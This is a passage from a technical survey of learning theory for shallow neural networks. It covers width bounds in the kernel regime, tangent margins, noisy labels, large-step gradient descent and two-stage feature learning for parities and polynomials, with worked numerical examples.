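It remains to prove that no neuron moves farther than r. Suppose that some neuron does so before step T, and let t be the first step at which this happens. Up to then L_τ(W̄) was at most ε/4, so the summed inequality gives

‖W_t − W̄‖² ≤ λ² + ηtε/2 ≤ 2λ².

The weights are therefore within √2·λ of W̄. Since W̄ = W_0 + λU, they have moved at most (1 + √2)λ in the direction U.

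Every step also makes progress in that direction. Let Q(W) be the average of −ℓ′(z_i) over the training examples. The margin of U never fell below 3γ/4, so each step increased the inner product of the weights with U by at least ηQ(W_τ) · 3γ/4. Dividing the total movement by 3γ/4 gives

η Σ Q(W_τ) ≤ 4(1 + √2)λ/(3γ) < 4λ/γ.

Each step moves each neuron by at most ηQ(W_τ)/√m. So no neuron can have moved as far as 4λ/(γ√m) = r, which contradicts the choice of t.

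The bound on L_t(W̄) therefore holds for all T steps. With T = 2λ²/(ηε), each term in the bound on the average loss is at most ε/2, which proves the theorem.

This bound on the sum of Q keeps powers of 1/ε out of the required width. Ji and Telgarsky point out that earlier proofs bounded the sum with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which introduces a factor of √t. Since training takes about 1/ε steps, the width those proofs require grows as a power of 1/ε.

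The sum also bounds the number of training errors more tightly than the loss does. The average of Q over the run is at most 2ε/(λγ), which is 0.0057 in the example. Some iterate therefore misclassifies at most 1.1% of the training examples, whereas an average loss of 0.1 only guarantees that some iterate misclassifies at most 14.4%.

### What polylogarithmic width hides

In the same example, a width of about 5 × 10¹⁴ neurons is sufficient, and training takes about 2.5 million steps with η = 1. Each neuron moves at most 0.0006. In the next table, one quantity changes at a time, with δ = 0.01 throughout.

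| n | ε | γ | λ | Sufficient width | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 351 | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 million |
| 1 billion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 440 | 7.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 million |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 535 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 570 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3,507 | 5.0 × 10²² | 250 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 70 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 98,000 |

With a million times as many examples, the theorem requires only 1.6 times as many neurons, but with a margin γ one-tenth as large, it requires a hundred million times as many. Even at γ = ½, the largest possible value, it requires more than a billion neurons.

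Almost all of this width is needed to control switching during training. When γ is 0.1, about 9,200 neurons are enough at initialisation for U to keep half its margin on all thousand examples.

Nitanda and colleagues have a milder dependence on the margin, for smooth activations. With the 1/√m factor, their width for a test error of ε is of order 1/(γ⁴ε²), and with no factor in front of the sum it is of order 1/(γ²ε). For γ = ε = 0.1, these are a million and a thousand, compared with 10⁸ for 1/γ⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the 1/√m factor, the polylogarithmic width becomes the smaller one only when ε is below γ², or 0.01 in this case. (The comparison is rough, because the same data can have different margins under different activations.)

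### How large the tangent margin is

The width is polylogarithmic in n only if γ does not shrink quickly as the dataset grows. If the classes are linearly separable with margin γ₀, then u(z) can be the same separating direction for every z, which gives γ = γ₀/2 for any number of examples.

Random labels give a much smaller margin. The tangent margin is at most the length of the average of the n feature vectors, each multiplied by its label. With random signs these vectors mostly cancel, and their average has length about 1/√(2n), or 0.022 for a thousand examples. The factor 1/γ⁸ is then at least of order n⁴, the same power of n as in Song and Yang's theorem for the squared loss. For a thousand random labels, the theorem requires at least about 8 × 10¹⁹ neurons.

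Ji and Telgarsky also show that γ is positive for any labels as long as no two inputs are parallel. However, their general lower bound on γ is of order 1/n³, and substituting it into the width formula gives a factor of n²⁴.

Noisy XOR data lie between these cases. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates are (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and −1 if they are (0, 1) or (0, −1). The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs that carry no information about the label, and a factor of 1/√(d − 1) scales every input to length 1. No linear classifier can separate the classes, because the two positive points and the two negative points have the same midpoint.

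A tangent margin still exists. For a neuron with a positive output weight, u(z) depends on which of the first two coordinates of z is larger in absolute value. If the first is larger, the neuron moves farther out along the first axis. If the second is larger, it moves towards zero along the second axis. Ji and Telgarsky proved that this gives a margin of at least 1/(60d). The constant is conservative, since evaluating their integral for large d gives about 0.225/d.

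There are 2^d distinct inputs, so even if the training set contains all of them, the margin falls only like 1/ln n and the required width is polylogarithmic in n. But at d = 10, where there are only 1,024 distinct inputs, the width formula with this u, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 gives more than 10¹⁹ neurons.

Some dependence on 1/γ is unavoidable for this kind of proof. For four noisy XOR inputs that differ only in their first two coordinates, the noise coordinates contribute a random number of size about √(d − 2) to a neuron's input, while the first two contribute about 1 (leaving out the common scaling). Most neurons are therefore active on all four inputs or on none. If every neuron behaves this way, the linearised network is linear on these four inputs and cannot separate them. Ji and Telgarsky proved that this happens with probability at least ½ when d ≥ 20 and m ≤ √(d − 2)/4.

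In terms of the margin, the width must be at least of order 1/√γ, which is far below 1/γ⁸. For d = 10,000, the lower bound rules out only networks with 24 or fewer neurons. It also applies only to the linearised network, so gradient descent might still solve the problem by moving the neurons farther.

Researchers can also measure the margin directly by solving for the best separator of the initial gradients. *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) measured it on three non-linear datasets, including a version of XOR with a gap between the classes. The Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn curves instead of using fixed activations, had a positive margin that grew with width. Two-layer ReLU networks with the same number of parameters had smaller margins throughout.

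### Error on new examples

To bound the error on new examples, Ji and Telgarsky assume that the margin condition holds for almost every input from the data distribution, not just for the training set. They consider all networks whose neurons are within r of their initial positions. The Rademacher complexity of this class, which measures how well its members can match random signs on n inputs, is at most r√(m/n) = 4λ/(γ√n). The width cancels. At the iterate with the lowest training loss, the probability of an error on a new example is at most

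2ε + 4λ/(γ√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

For the thousand examples above, the middle term is about 444, so the bound is useless because a probability is never more than 1. With 3 × 10¹⁰ examples the middle term falls to about 0.11, but 2ε adds 0.2. Lowering the bound to 0.1 requires about 1.8 × 10¹¹ examples with ε = 0.025. In general, the number of examples needed is of order 1/(γ⁴ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

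Stochastic gradient descent has a better guarantee. If every step uses a fresh example, about 1/(γ²ε) examples are enough for an average error of ε over the run. For noisy XOR and a fixed target error, that is on the order of d² examples, up to logarithmic factors. Ji and Telgarsky cite a 2018 result by Wei and colleagues that every classifier based on the tangent kernel needs about d² examples on this data, so the margin-based bound matches the lower bound for the kernel regime up to logarithmic factors.

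Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved the corresponding rate for ordinary gradient descent. Up to logarithmic factors, when the step size times the number of steps equals n, the expected logistic loss on new data, averaged over the run, is of order 1/(nγ²), and this is the best possible dependence on n and γ. For γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, 1/(nγ²) is 0.01, whereas the earlier rate 1/(γ²√n) is 1.

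Part of the improvement comes from a tighter limit on how far the weights can move. The 2019 bound allows every neuron to move the maximum distance r, for a total distance of r√m = 4λ/γ, or about 14,000 in the example. The distance argument allows a total of only (1 + √2)λ, or about 850. Lei and colleagues use the total distance wherever a neuron is too far from its switching point to switch for a given input, because its output is then linear in its weights. In the few remaining cases, they use the cruder limit on each neuron.

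The other part is a bound for smooth losses that is tighter when the training loss is small. Without the sharper measure of distance, the bound would give only 1/(nγ⁴). The required width is still of order 1/γ⁸, up to logarithmic factors.

An experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, suggests that the predicted d²/n rate holds at much smaller widths. They trained two-layer networks with 128 neurons on noisy XOR data for 500 steps, varying n with d fixed at 6 and d with n fixed at 64. The test error was about 0.15d²/n, or 0.08 for d = 6 and n = 64. The theorems do not cover networks this narrow, and the agreement with the predicted rate does not show that the neurons stayed near their initial weights.

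The method also extends to deeper networks. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, proved that polylogarithmic width is enough for these too. With several trained layers, the linearised network has a constant term, so the proofs must show that the network is almost linear near its initial weights, which makes the required width grow quickly with depth. For the training loss, Li and colleagues reduced the width's dependence on the number of layers from the 22nd power to the 16th, but their bound on new data also requires a width of order n³.

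### Noisy labels

A tangent margin on the whole data distribution rules out noisy labels, because if the same input can occur with either label, no change to the weights raises the margin for both. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, therefore compare the expected logistic loss of gradient descent with OPT, here the lowest that any measurable function attains. In the earlier example with 70% majority labels, OPT is 0.611.

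The reference point again comes from a function u of the initial weights, but u(z) can now have any length up to a bound B. The resulting reference model only needs an expected loss close to OPT and no longer has to separate the classes. If the step size and the scale of the network are chosen suitably, the excess loss after training comes from the excess loss of the reference model, the error from linearising the network, the limited number of steps and the limited number of examples.

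Noisy data require more neurons because the linearisation error τ must be smaller, and a smaller τ requires a wider network. Changing a margin by at most τ multiplies the logistic loss by at most e^τ. If the reference model has a loss of 0.01, a τ of 0.69 could at most double it, adding 0.01. If the loss is 0.611, the same τ could add 0.611, and keeping the increase below 0.01 requires a τ of about 0.016.

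On clean data, Ji and colleagues need a width of order B⁸. This recovers the polylogarithmic result, because B can be of order ln(1/ε)/γ when the data have a tangent margin γ. On noisy data, the width for an excess loss of order ε is 1/ε⁸ if the user knows how far the weights should move and stops training at that distance, and 1/ε^(40/3) otherwise. For ε = 0.1, these widths are 10⁸ and 2 × 10¹³ neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

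The guarantee covers every distribution with bounded inputs. If the width and the number of steps grow at suitable rates with n, the method is consistent, meaning that its expected loss converges to OPT and its error rate converges to the lowest possible one. The network's probability estimates 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) also converge to the true probabilities of the label +1.

Ji and colleagues checked whether the reference models in their theorem can be small enough to matter in practice. They trained linear models on the initial tangent features to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, stopping when the size of the weights divided by √n was about ½. The test errors were about 0.01 for 1 against 5 and 0.08 for 3 against 5. The theorem's finite-sample term is much larger than these errors because it includes a factor of d^(3/2), about 22,000 for 784-pixel images.

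The proof requires training to stop early, before the network fits the noisy labels. For one-dimensional inputs, Ji and colleagues also proved that fitting every training label can be harmful for any classifier that does not change its prediction between neighbouring examples with the same label. Suppose the majority label is +1 everywhere and 30% of the labels are −1. About 9% of neighbouring pairs then both have the label −1, and the classifier predicts −1 between them, where it is wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%. Its error rate is therefore at least about 33.6% however large the training set is, compared with 30% for always predicting +1. Nobody has shown that this argument holds for high-dimensional inputs, where some methods that fit noisy labels perfectly still predict well.

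## Leaky activations at any width and with large steps

The theorems for ReLU networks need most of their width to limit how many neurons switch between active and inactive during training, because a neuron gets no gradient from an example on which it is inactive. An activation whose slope never falls below a positive constant α, such as the leaky ReLU, has no inactive neurons. If a linear classifier separates the data, moving the weights in one fixed direction improves the output on every example, whatever their current values. Proofs that use this direction work at any width and from any starting point. They also allow step sizes so large that the loss rises before it falls.

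### One direction for all weights

Let q be a unit vector with y_i(q·x_i) ≥ γ on every training example, so γ is now the margin of a linear classifier. Take a network with the 1/√m factor, fixed output signs a_j and slopes between α and 1. Let U be the direction in weight space that moves each neuron j along a_j q/√m. It has length 1. Moving the hidden weights in this direction changes the margin of example i at the rate

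y_i⟨∇N(x_i; w), U⟩ = s_i · y_i(q·x_i),

where s_i is the average slope of the neurons on x_i. The output signs drop out because each a_j appears twice. Since s_i is at least α, the rate is at least αγ for every w. With g again the average of −ℓ′ for the logistic loss f, the chain rule gives

‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ αγ · g(w),

which is a proxy PL inequality over the whole weight space. For a ReLU, s_i is the fraction of neurons active on x_i and can be zero.

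A linear margin of 0.2 gives a tangent margin of at least 0.1. The inequality above then holds for a single leaky neuron, whereas Ji and Telgarsky's theorem required about 5 × 10¹⁴ ReLU neurons for a tangent margin of 0.1 in the earlier example.

### When some labels are wrong

Brutzkus and colleagues used a similar argument in 2018 for the hinge loss and data without label noise. *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2021) extended it to data with wrong labels. In this section, OPT is the lowest error rate of any linear classifier sign(q·x), and q is now the vector that attains it. An adversary may choose which labels to flip after seeing the inputs.

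The direction U no longer helps on every example. Choose any cut-off γ, which only the proof uses:

- If q is right with a margin of at least γ, U raises the example's margin at a rate of at least αγ.
- If q is right with a smaller margin, U does not lower the example's margin.
- If q is wrong, U lowers the example's margin at a rate of at most |q·x_i|.

Since −ℓ′ never exceeds 1, averaging over the examples gives

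‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ γ(α g(w) − r),

where r is the sum of three terms: the fraction of examples on which q is right with a margin below γ, the fraction on which q is wrong, and 1/γ times the average of |q·x_i|, counting correctly classified examples as zero. If the activation is smooth, the proxy PL theorem then says that gradient descent reaches g ≤ r/α + ε. Twice this value bounds the training error. Frei and Gu derived the result this way. They state the lower bound on the rate for every example separately, which cannot be right for an example that q misclassifies, but the proof only needs the average.

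How small r can be depends on the inputs. If they have length at most 1 and none lies within γ₀ of the boundary of q, setting γ = γ₀ gives r ≤ (1 + 1/γ₀)OPT. For γ₀ = 0.2 and α = ½, the error bound is 24 · OPT, so if one label in a thousand is wrong, the error is at most 2.4%.

If inputs also lie near the boundary, a smaller γ reduces the first term of r but increases the last. The first term is proportional to γ and the last, up to a logarithmic factor, to OPT/γ. Setting γ to about √OPT balances them and gives an error of O(√OPT), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound requires the tails of the input distribution to fall at least exponentially in every direction, so that misclassified inputs rarely lie far from the boundary. It also requires the density along every direction to be bounded, so that few inputs lie close to the boundary. Log-concave distributions with mean zero and unit variance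 in every direction satisfy both conditions.

The square root makes the bound much larger than OPT when OPT is small. For Gaussian inputs and OPT = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.073/α, or 15% for α = ½, if the wrong labels fall on the inputs farthest from the boundary. Frei and colleagues cite a specialised algorithm from 2017 that reaches O(OPT) for log-concave inputs.

Their original proof does not use a PL inequality. It follows the classical analysis of the perceptron, an early algorithm for linear classification, and tracks two quantities under stochastic gradient descent: the inner product ⟨w_t, U⟩ and the length ‖w_t‖. As long as g is above 2r/α, each step increases the inner product by at least ηγr on average. The squared length grows by at most 3η per step. The inner product cannot exceed the length, so when training starts at zero, ηγrT is at most √(3ηT), which gives

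T ≤ 3/(ηγ²r²).

For γ = 0.2, r = 0.006 and η = 1, this is about 2.1 million steps. By then, some iterate has an expected error of at most 4r/α, or 4.8% for α = ½.

The bound on the length relies on the homogeneity of the leaky ReLU, which makes ⟨∇N(x; w), w⟩ equal to N(x; w). A step on an example with margin z then adds 2η · (−ℓ′(z))z to the squared length, plus a term of at most η, and (−ℓ′(z))z is at most 1. This proof therefore doesn't cover smooth activations, which are not exactly homogeneous. Frei and Gu's proof does, but it doesn't cover the leaky ReLU because of its kink.

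The perceptron-style proof also bounds the error on new data, because every step uses a fresh example. The bound does not depend on the network's width, even though a wide enough network could fit arbitrary labels. Frei and colleagues take this as evidence that training itself protects the network from label noise. However, the theorem does not cover training that reuses the same noisy examples.

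### Steps above the classical threshold

In the distance argument, the term η²‖∇f(w)‖² usually forces the step size to be small. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) shows how to cancel this term for logistic regression, where the model is linear. The paper assumes that the inputs have length at most 1, that a linear classifier q separates them with margin γ, and that gradient descent starts at w = 0.

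The trick is to add ηq/(2γ) to the reference point. Every example pushes the weights towards q, so ⟨∇f(w), q⟩ ≤ −γg(w). The extra piece therefore contributes at most −η²g(w) to the change in squared distance. Since ‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ g(w)² ≤ g(w), this cancels the unwanted term for any step size. The rest of the reference point is q · ln(γ²ηt)/γ, which has a loss of at most 1/(γ²ηt). The distance argument then gives

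average loss over t steps ≤ (1 + ln²(γ²ηt) + η²/4)/(γ²ηt).

A larger step size moves the reference point farther away, which accounts for the term η²/4.

The loss can oscillate under this bound, but it must eventually stop. The second derivative of the logistic loss never exceeds the loss, so the sharpness is at most the average loss. Once the loss reaches 1/η, the sharpness is at most half the stability threshold of 2/η, and Wu and colleagues proved that the loss falls at every later step.

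Training thus has up to two phases. The unstable phase lasts at most on the order of max(η, n)/γ² steps when η is at least 1, ignoring logarithms. After t further steps in the stable phase, the loss is of order 1/(γ²ηt), up to logarithms. A larger η lengthens the unstable phase but speeds up the stable one. With a budget of T steps, η = γ²T/120 leaves at least half of them for the stable phase and gives

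L(w_T) ≤ 480 · ln²(γ⁴T²)/(γ⁴T²).

The theorem requires the number of steps T to be at least 120n/γ², which is three million for γ = 0.2 and n = 1,000 examples. The step size is then 1,000 and the final loss is at most 0.000018. With a step size of 1, the loss falls from the start, but the guaranteed bound after three million steps is weaker, at 0.0012.

With a constant step size, gradient descent cannot always beat the 1/t rate without some instability. Wu and colleagues constructed two examples in which a loss that never rises during training stays above a constant divided by t after t steps. A step size that increases as the loss falls can beat this rate without oscillation.

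### Why the loss rises and then falls

*Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with the function e^(−x)y². The curvature in the y direction is 2e^(−x) when y is zero, so the valley flattens as x grows. Each gradient descent step multiplies y by 1 − 2ηe^(−x) and increases x by η times the current loss.

With η = 10 and a starting point of x = 2, y = 0.1, the multiplier is about −1.7, so y changes sign and |y| grows. The loss rises from 0.0014 to 0.032 in four steps. But the rising loss also increases x faster, and by the fourth step x has passed ln 10 ≈ 2.30, where the multiplier is −1. From then on |y| shrinks, and after three more steps the loss is 0.00003.

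In logistic regression, x corresponds to the size of the weights along the separating direction and y to the oscillation across it. The gradient pushes the weights along the separating direction even when there is no oscillation. Tarmoun and colleagues proved convergence rates for linear classifiers on certain symmetric datasets, where the same feedback ends the unstable phase. They also found that a large step can leave some oscillation, so after a finite number of steps the weights point less closely towards the classifier with the largest margin.

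### Large steps for two-layer networks

Wu and colleagues also extended their theorem to ReLU networks in the kernel regime, but the required width grows at least as fast as η². If η is proportional to T, a run of three million steps needs about 9 × 10¹² neurons, ignoring constants.

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*, removed the width requirement for smooth activations σ with slopes between α and 1. Their network has the factor 1/m and fixed output signs. They write the step size as mη to compensate for each neuron's small gradient. The activation must also be nearly homogeneous, meaning σ(z) and zσ′(z) differ by at most a constant κ. The data must be linearly separable with margin γ.

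The proof only needs the loss to be convex in the output. Let the reference point v give neuron j the weights λa_j q, for some positive number λ. For any w, the inner product y_i⟨∇N(x_i; w), w⟩ is within κ of the current margin, while y_i⟨∇N(x_i; w), v⟩ is at least αγλ. Since the logistic loss ℓ is convex and decreasing, this gives

⟨∇f(w), w − v⟩ ≥ f(w) − ℓ(αγλ − κ).

This is a proxy convexity inequality with g = f. It holds for every w, but only for reference points of this form. For γ = 0.2, α = ½, κ = 0 and λ = 50, the last term is 0.0067. The squared distance from zero to v is mλ², and its factor m cancels the m in the step size, so the result does not depend on the width.

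Cai and colleagues proved that training has the same two phases. With η proportional to T and T at least of order n/(α²γ²), the final loss is of order 1/(α⁴γ⁴T²), with no logarithmic factor. Halving α makes this bound sixteen times larger. The two examples that limit monotone training in logistic regression also limit it here. Once the loss is low enough, the smallest margin divided by the norm of the weights rises almost steadily.

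They conjecture that the theorem holds under weaker assumptions, and one of their experiments supports this. They trained 20 neurons on four XOR points, which no linear classifier can separate. The activation was 0.5z + 0.125 ln(1 + e^z), whose slope stays between 0.5 and 0.625. Larger steps again led to a lower loss once the oscillation had ended.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Wu and colleagues also gave an upper bound for stochastic gradient descent but could not tell whether large steps help there. Random batches make the question harder because the loss can rise by chance even when the step size is small.

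In *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (June 2026), Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues call training stable at the current weights if the expected loss after the next random batch is no higher than the current loss. For linear classifiers and two-layer networks with any number of classes, training is stable whenever the loss is below a threshold that shrinks as the step size grows. They proved that, for any step size, the lowest expected loss seen in T steps falls like 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. An unlucky batch can push the weights out of the stable region, but with high probability they return within a bounded number of steps.

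Repeated exits stood in the way of a faster rate. In November 2026, Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD with Large Learning Rates*, solved this problem by waiting until the loss is well below the threshold. Let δ be the allowed probability of failure, and suppose that the loss has fallen to δ/3 of the threshold. Inside the stable region the expected loss never rises. A non-negative quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ/3 of ever climbing from δ/3 of a level to that level. So with probability at least 1 − δ/3, training never leaves the stable region again. With a step size parameter η = cT, they proved that

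L(w_T) ≤ 48/(δγ̃²cT²)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where γ̃ is an effective margin defined below. This is the O(1/T²) rate for the last iterate, at any width and batch size. (The paper also presents this as a logarithmic improvement on Cai and colleagues' result for full batches, but that earlier bound has no logarithm either.)

The theorem holds only for a tiny constant c. In one experiment, Emmanouilidis and colleagues trained 16 hidden neurons on features that a large pretrained network extracted from 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, in batches of 80. With c between 0.8 and 3.2, the final loss fell roughly like 1/T² for runs of up to T = 6,400 steps. For this dataset and batch size, the theorem requires c to be below 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ even with the largest possible margin. The experiment therefore supports the rate, but with step sizes more than two million times larger than the proof permits.

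### How close to linear the networks are

Both 2026 papers require the slopes to lie between α and 1, with α above 1/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.2, the slope must stay above 0.83. Cai and colleagues allow any positive α because they consider two classes and a single output. With several classes, each class has its own output and hidden weights, so the average slope can differ between outputs.

Suppose the best linear classifier gives an example a score of 0.8 for the correct class and 0.6 for a wrong one, a margin of 0.2. Moving the network's weights in the corresponding direction changes each class's output at a rate equal to that class's score times the output's average slope. If the slopes are 0.7 for the correct class and 1 for the wrong one, the rates are 0.56 and 0.6. The wrong class's output therefore grows faster than the correct one's, which reduces the network's margin on this example.

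Emmanouilidis and colleagues bound the worst case by the effective margin

γ̃ = αγ − (1 − α) = α(1 + γ) − 1,

which is positive exactly when α is above 1/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.2 and α = 0.9, it is only 0.08. The bounds contain 1/γ̃², so they are 6.25 times weaker than with the full margin of 0.2, even before the smaller γ̃ reduces the permitted c. For 2,000 examples in two classes, batches of 80, δ = 0.1 and the activation 0.9z + 0.1 tanh(z), c can be at most 4 × 10⁻¹³. The O(1/T²) bound then applies only to runs of at least 5.6 × 10¹³ steps.

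Networks with such activations are nearly linear. If an activation has slopes between 0.9 and 1 and equals 0 at 0, its output at z differs from 0.95z by at most 0.05|z|. The whole network can be further from linear, but only if large contributions from different neurons cancel. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the slopes were between 0.95 and 1, and the pretrained network had already transformed the inputs non-linearly.

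The theorems for leaky networks, including those that allow a small α, also compare the network only with a linear classifier. Setting α = 1 makes the network linear and gives the best bounds. The results guarantee that a hidden layer does not stop gradient descent from finding a good linear rule, but they don't show that the layer helps. On noisy XOR data, x and −x always have the same label, so every linear classifier sign(q·x) gets at least one of the two wrong. OPT is therefore at least ½, and the theorems guarantee nothing better than guessing.

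## Features first, then a convex fit of the output layer

The proofs for the kernel regime and for leaky activations compare the network with a linear model whose features (the functions of the input it combines) do not depend on the labels. In other proofs, the hidden layer learns its features first. One or a few gradient steps turn the hidden weights towards the input directions that determine the label. Training then freezes the hidden layer and fits only the output weights.

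When the hidden weights w_j and biases b_j are frozen, the network f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j) is linear in the output weights a_j, so the second stage is a convex problem and the distance argument applies without a proxy. The first stage only has to produce features for which some output weight vector a* with small norm fits the data.

### What the first gradient reveals about a parity

In a parity problem, the input x consists of d random signs and the label y is the product of k of them. The learner does not know which k. For k = 2, this is XOR. Parities are hard to learn because the product over any other set of coordinates has zero correlation with the label. For k = 3, for example, a guess with two correct coordinates is no more correlated with the label than a guess with none.

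Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, proved a two-stage theorem for this problem with ReLU networks and the hinge loss. Their neurons start in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights of ±1, so the initial output is zero. For a neuron with output weight a, the expected gradient of the weight on coordinate j is then

−a · E[ y x_j · 1{the neuron is active on x} ].

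Since x_j² = 1, multiplying y by x_j removes x_j from the product if coordinate j is relevant and adds it if not. The gradient therefore measures how strongly the neuron's activity correlates with a product of k − 1 coordinates if j is relevant, and of k + 1 coordinates otherwise.

Barak and colleagues draw the initial hidden weights as random signs. A neuron is then active when a majority vote among its inputs, some with flipped signs, is positive. The correlation of this vote with k − 1 coordinates is (d − k)/(k − 1) times as large as its correlation with k + 1. The table below gives the sizes for d = 51. Its last column gives the number of examples at which the typical random error in one entry is half the difference between relevant and irrelevant entries.

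| k | Relevant entry | Irrelevant entry | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 660 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 1.7 million |

In general, finding the relevant coordinates this way takes on the order of d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem uses batches of order d^k, because the total error across all the irrelevant weights must also be small.

The theorem covers only even k. Flipping the sign of every input reverses a majority vote but leaves the product of an even number of coordinates unchanged, so the vote and the product have zero correlation. This makes every entry of the expected gradient zero when k is odd.

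### A short vector of output weights

The first step uses weight decay to erase the old hidden weights, so the new ones are a multiple of the negative gradient. The step size is chosen to give each relevant coordinate a weight of size 1/(2k). At d = 51, this step size is about 4.5 for k = 2 and 109 for k = 4.

For k = 2, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are relevant and write s = (x₁ + x₂)/4. Half of the neurons now compute approximately σ(s + b) or σ(−s + b), with various biases b. Four of them are enough to reproduce the label:

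x₁x₂ = 4σ(s) + 4σ(−s) − σ(s + ½) − σ(−s + ½).

The reference point is therefore a* = (4, 4, −1, −1), which has length √34 and zero hinge loss. If the output layer contains only these four neurons, the gradient norm is at most √1.25. Starting from zero output weights, the distance argument guarantees an average hinge loss of at most 0.1 after 34 × 1.25/0.1² = 4,250 steps, so at least one iterate has an error rate of at most 10%.

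Extra copies of the useful neurons do not weaken this guarantee. With c copies of each, the gradient can be √c times longer, but splitting the weights in a* evenly among the copies can make a* √c times shorter. Useless neurons also lengthen the gradient but do not shorten a*, so they increase the number of steps in the bound.

For larger k, the proof uses neurons with suitable biases whose initial weights on the k relevant coordinates all have the same sign. The signs match with probability 2^(1−k). A width of k · 2^k · ln(8k/ε) provides enough of these neurons for an expected loss of ε. For k = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is about 370 neurons, regardless of d.

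### Why fixed features need so many dimensions

There are "d choose k" possible parities, which is 19,600 for d = 50 and k = 3. As functions of a random input, they all have mean square 1 and zero correlation with each other, so they behave like perpendicular unit vectors. A method with D fixed features can only output functions in a space of at most D dimensions. The squared lengths of the projections of all the parities onto this space add up to at most D. Averaged over the parities, the best expected squared loss is therefore at least

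1 − D/19,600.

With 1,000 features, this is 0.95, barely better than the loss of 1 from always predicting zero. An average loss of 0.1 requires at least 17,640 features.

For the hinge loss, Barak and colleagues give a bound that also depends on the norm of the output weights. If the feature vector has norm at most 1, the output weights have norm at most R, and DR² < ε²(d choose k), then some parity has a loss above 1 − ε.

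The linearised network is a fixed-feature method with one feature for each weight. A ReLU network with 10 neurons and 30 inputs has 320 weights including biases, and there are 27,405 parities with k = 4. Its linearisation can therefore reduce the squared loss, averaged over these parities, by at most 1.2%. Yet Barak and colleagues trained networks of this size on these parities, and for at least one learning rate, at least 20% of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Networks this small can succeed only if the hidden layer adapts to the parity.

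For parities, learning the features reduces the number of neurons needed, but not necessarily the number of examples. A kernel method trained on N examples outputs a combination of N functions that depend on the inputs but not on the labels. By the same counting argument, N must be on the order of "d choose k", but the batches in the two-stage theorem are at least that large. A gap in the number of examples requires a target whose relevant directions are easier to find.

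### Polynomials in a few directions

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved such a gap for Gaussian inputs and labels given by a polynomial of degree p, plus noise. The polynomial depends on the input only through r directions, with r much smaller than d. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Subtract the best constant and linear fit from the labels.
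2. Take one gradient step on the hidden weights with a step size of about √d, and use weight decay to erase the initial weights.
3. Redraw the biases at random.
4. Freeze the hidden layer and fit the output weights under the squared loss, with a penalty on large weights.

The first gradient for neuron j is approximately −2a_j Hw_j/√(2π), where H is the average Hessian of the target polynomial. The target varies only along the r relevant directions, so H maps every initial weight vector into their span. After this gradient step, the hidden layer resembles random features in r dimensions instead of d.

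The signal in this gradient has length of order 1/√d, while the random error from n examples has length of order √(d/n). The two are equal at n = d², so the first stage needs about d² examples. The theorem requires about d²r + dr^p examples and r^p neurons, while kernel methods need about d^p examples. Ignoring constants, for d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, the theorem requires 21,600 examples and 16 neurons, while a kernel method needs 100 million examples. Collecting new data for the second stage would reduce the dr^p term to r^p.

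The theorem assumes that H has rank r, so that the gradient reveals every relevant direction. The number of examples it requires grows with the 2p-th power of a condition number, which is large when H is weak in some direction. For p = 4, doubling the condition number multiplies the dr^p term by 256.

The product x₁x₂ satisfies the rank assumption, but x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second derivatives average to zero. Damian and colleagues proved a lower bound for polynomials of a single direction that violate the assumption. The bound suggests that gradient-based training needs at least about d^(p/2) examples, or a million for d = 100 and p = 6. This estimate of the number of examples is heuristic, because the proof allows adversarial errors in the gradients, whereas sampling errors are random.

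In an experiment with d = 10, the target was the sum of a quadratic and a quartic term in one direction, each contributing half of the mean square. Random features and the tangent kernel learned only the quadratic term, and their excess loss stayed near ½. The two-stage algorithm reached nearly zero excess loss with 100 neurons. It learned the direction from the quadratic term, so fitting the quartic term became a one-dimensional problem.

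The learned features also transfer to other tasks. For a new polynomial in the same r directions, refitting the output layer takes about r^p examples, regardless of d. This works even for polynomials whose own first gradient would not reveal the directions.

### Features from the inputs or the architecture

The choice of input distribution can make a parity easier to learn. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) uses an odd k and a distribution in which half of the examples are uniform. In the other half, the k relevant signs are all equal, so each equals the label. Overall, every relevant coordinate therefore has a correlation of ½ with the label, while irrelevant coordinates have none. The first gradient step finds the relevant coordinates without the extreme precision that uniform inputs require.

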